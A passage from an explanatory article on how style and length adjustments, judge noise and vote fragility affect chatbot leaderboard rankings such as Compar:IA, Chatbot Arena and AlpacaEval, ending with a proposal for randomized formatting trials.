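| FrontierMath (maths) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

If the adjustments had removed error, we might expect the adjusted rankings to agree better with measured capability. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for everything lowered it on six.

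None of the changes is clearly different from zero, so this isn't a refutation. For the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the effect of adjusting for formatting is −0.079 to +0.054, and for the full adjustment it is −0.199 to +0.005. The seven benchmarks are also not independent tests, since they cover many of the same models and use the same votes. The comparison with the Epoch index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest among the public leaderboard's examples.

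Even a clear drop in correlation would be hard to interpret. If capable models tend to use more formatting, a bias toward formatting pushes the raw ranking closer to capability by accident. Removing the bias would then lower the correlation, even though voters had been swayed by something irrelevant. On Compar:IA, a model's average formatting has a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. But that rating comes from the same votes, so the correlation can't show whether capable models format more or voters just like formatting.

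The results don't prove the adjustment correct either. Adjusting for formatting brought Compar:IA's ranking slightly closer to four versions of Arena's, by between 0.008 and 0.072, but these changes could be due to chance. Arena's rankings also come from voters who may share the same tastes. The rise to 0.98 in AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena likewise shows better agreement with preferences, not with capability.

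Maths and coding benchmarks also measure only part of what users of a French chatbot want. A model could deserve a high rank for writing clear letters to the tax office and still do badly on FrontierMath. So whether a model is overrated depends on what its rank is meant to reflect, what voters enjoy or which problems the model can solve.

### Whether the change exceeds noise

A rank reversal is not evidence about style if the two models' scores never clearly differed. AI judges also add some noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges assess the same answers from ten models ten times, with each judge's version fixed and its temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make the output repeatable. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro still disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons and 5.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

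Most of this noise averaged out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari resampled the prompts and verdicts many times to see how often neighbouring models kept their order. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, he couldn't reliably tell which model ranked higher in six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval. A perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many pairs unresolved. The exact counts depend on how close these ten models were, but a change of one or two places on either benchmark could easily be noise.

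Ayyagari also checked whether some disputed AlpacaEval results depended on length. He adjusted for length in two ways, by keeping only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length and by fitting a logistic regression for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,471 characters on average and Qwen3-235B wrote 2,577. All three judges with AlpacaEval results ranked Qwen3-235B higher on raw win rate. After adjustment, the order depended on the judge and the method. This is good evidence that length affects the comparison, but it does not show which model is better.

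The result was clearer for Qwen3-Next-80B and the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked higher under all three judges. It also wrote longer answers, which could have explained its lead, but it stayed ahead under both adjustments. An order that holds under several adjustments is easier to interpret than one that reverses, because the measured feature probably doesn't explain it, whether or not that feature has any value to readers.

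Rankings from human votes can be just as fragile at the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena and found that removing two of them was enough to replace GPT-4-1106-preview with GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a far weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Upsets like these strongly affect scores because the Bradley-Terry model gives them such a low probability.

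The data contained 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. With AI judges in place of voters, removing 9 of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader. MT-Bench was more robust, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355. These are worst cases because Huang and colleagues chose the votes for their influence, and losing two votes at random would very rarely matter. Still, the results show that the top two models were practically tied, so a swap between them under style control would not have been evidence about their style.

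A few odd votes are much less likely to explain GPT-5.3's rise of 46 places. To test a reversal, a researcher can resample the votes many times, compute the raw and adjusted rankings from each sample, and count how often the two models swap order between the two rankings. Zilinskas and colleagues used resampling to test changes in rating, though not in rank, and found that adjusting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. Statistical significance is evidence only that a change isn't due to chance. With enough votes, L's fall would be equally significant in the padding world and in the completeness world.

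### A randomized test of presentation

An experiment could distinguish the invented worlds by shortening L's answers. An editor would shorten each of the 800 long answers without dropping any fact, step or warning, and the site would randomly show each voter either the original or the shortened version. Shortening the answers would lower L's win rate on these prompts from 65% to 40% in the padding world, but leave it at 65% in the completeness world, because the shortened answers would still contain everything that had won the votes.

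Formatting is easier to randomize than length. The site could randomly show each answer either as the model wrote it or as plain text with the same words. Comparing battles in which one answer was formatted and the other plain would give the effect of formatting on votes. The site could also check whether the effect was the same for every model, as style control assumes, and whether it really is smaller in longer conversations.

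Such a trial need not be large. If formatting raised a win rate from 50% to 52.6%, the equivalent of the 11% estimate for bold type, about 2,900 votes on mixed pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Half of all battles would be mixed, so the site would need about 5,800 votes in total. Compar:IA has collected that many decisive French votes roughly every month since its launch.

Xu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on AI judges. They wrote each of 15 texts in a plain and an elaborate version, and four open models compared all 30 versions in both orders. Each judge did this for six sets of texts, giving 20,880 verdicts in total. Because the two versions of a text shared a single quality value, the verdicts determined the bias coefficient. In a follow-up with sets of different sizes, the evidence about that coefficient grew with the number of texts, whereas ordinary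 comparisons had provided none at any size.

LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials with voters, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. Existing experiments that showed people controlled pairs used a few readers or a few hundred pairs, too few to estimate effects as small as those in Compar:IA's votes.

A trial with voters would show how much presentation changes their choices, but not whether those choices are mistakes. To find that out, researchers would have to test how well each version serves readers, for example by timing people as they follow a recipe. If the formatted version served them better, voters would be right to prefer it, and a ranking that discounted formatting would be less accurate than the raw one.
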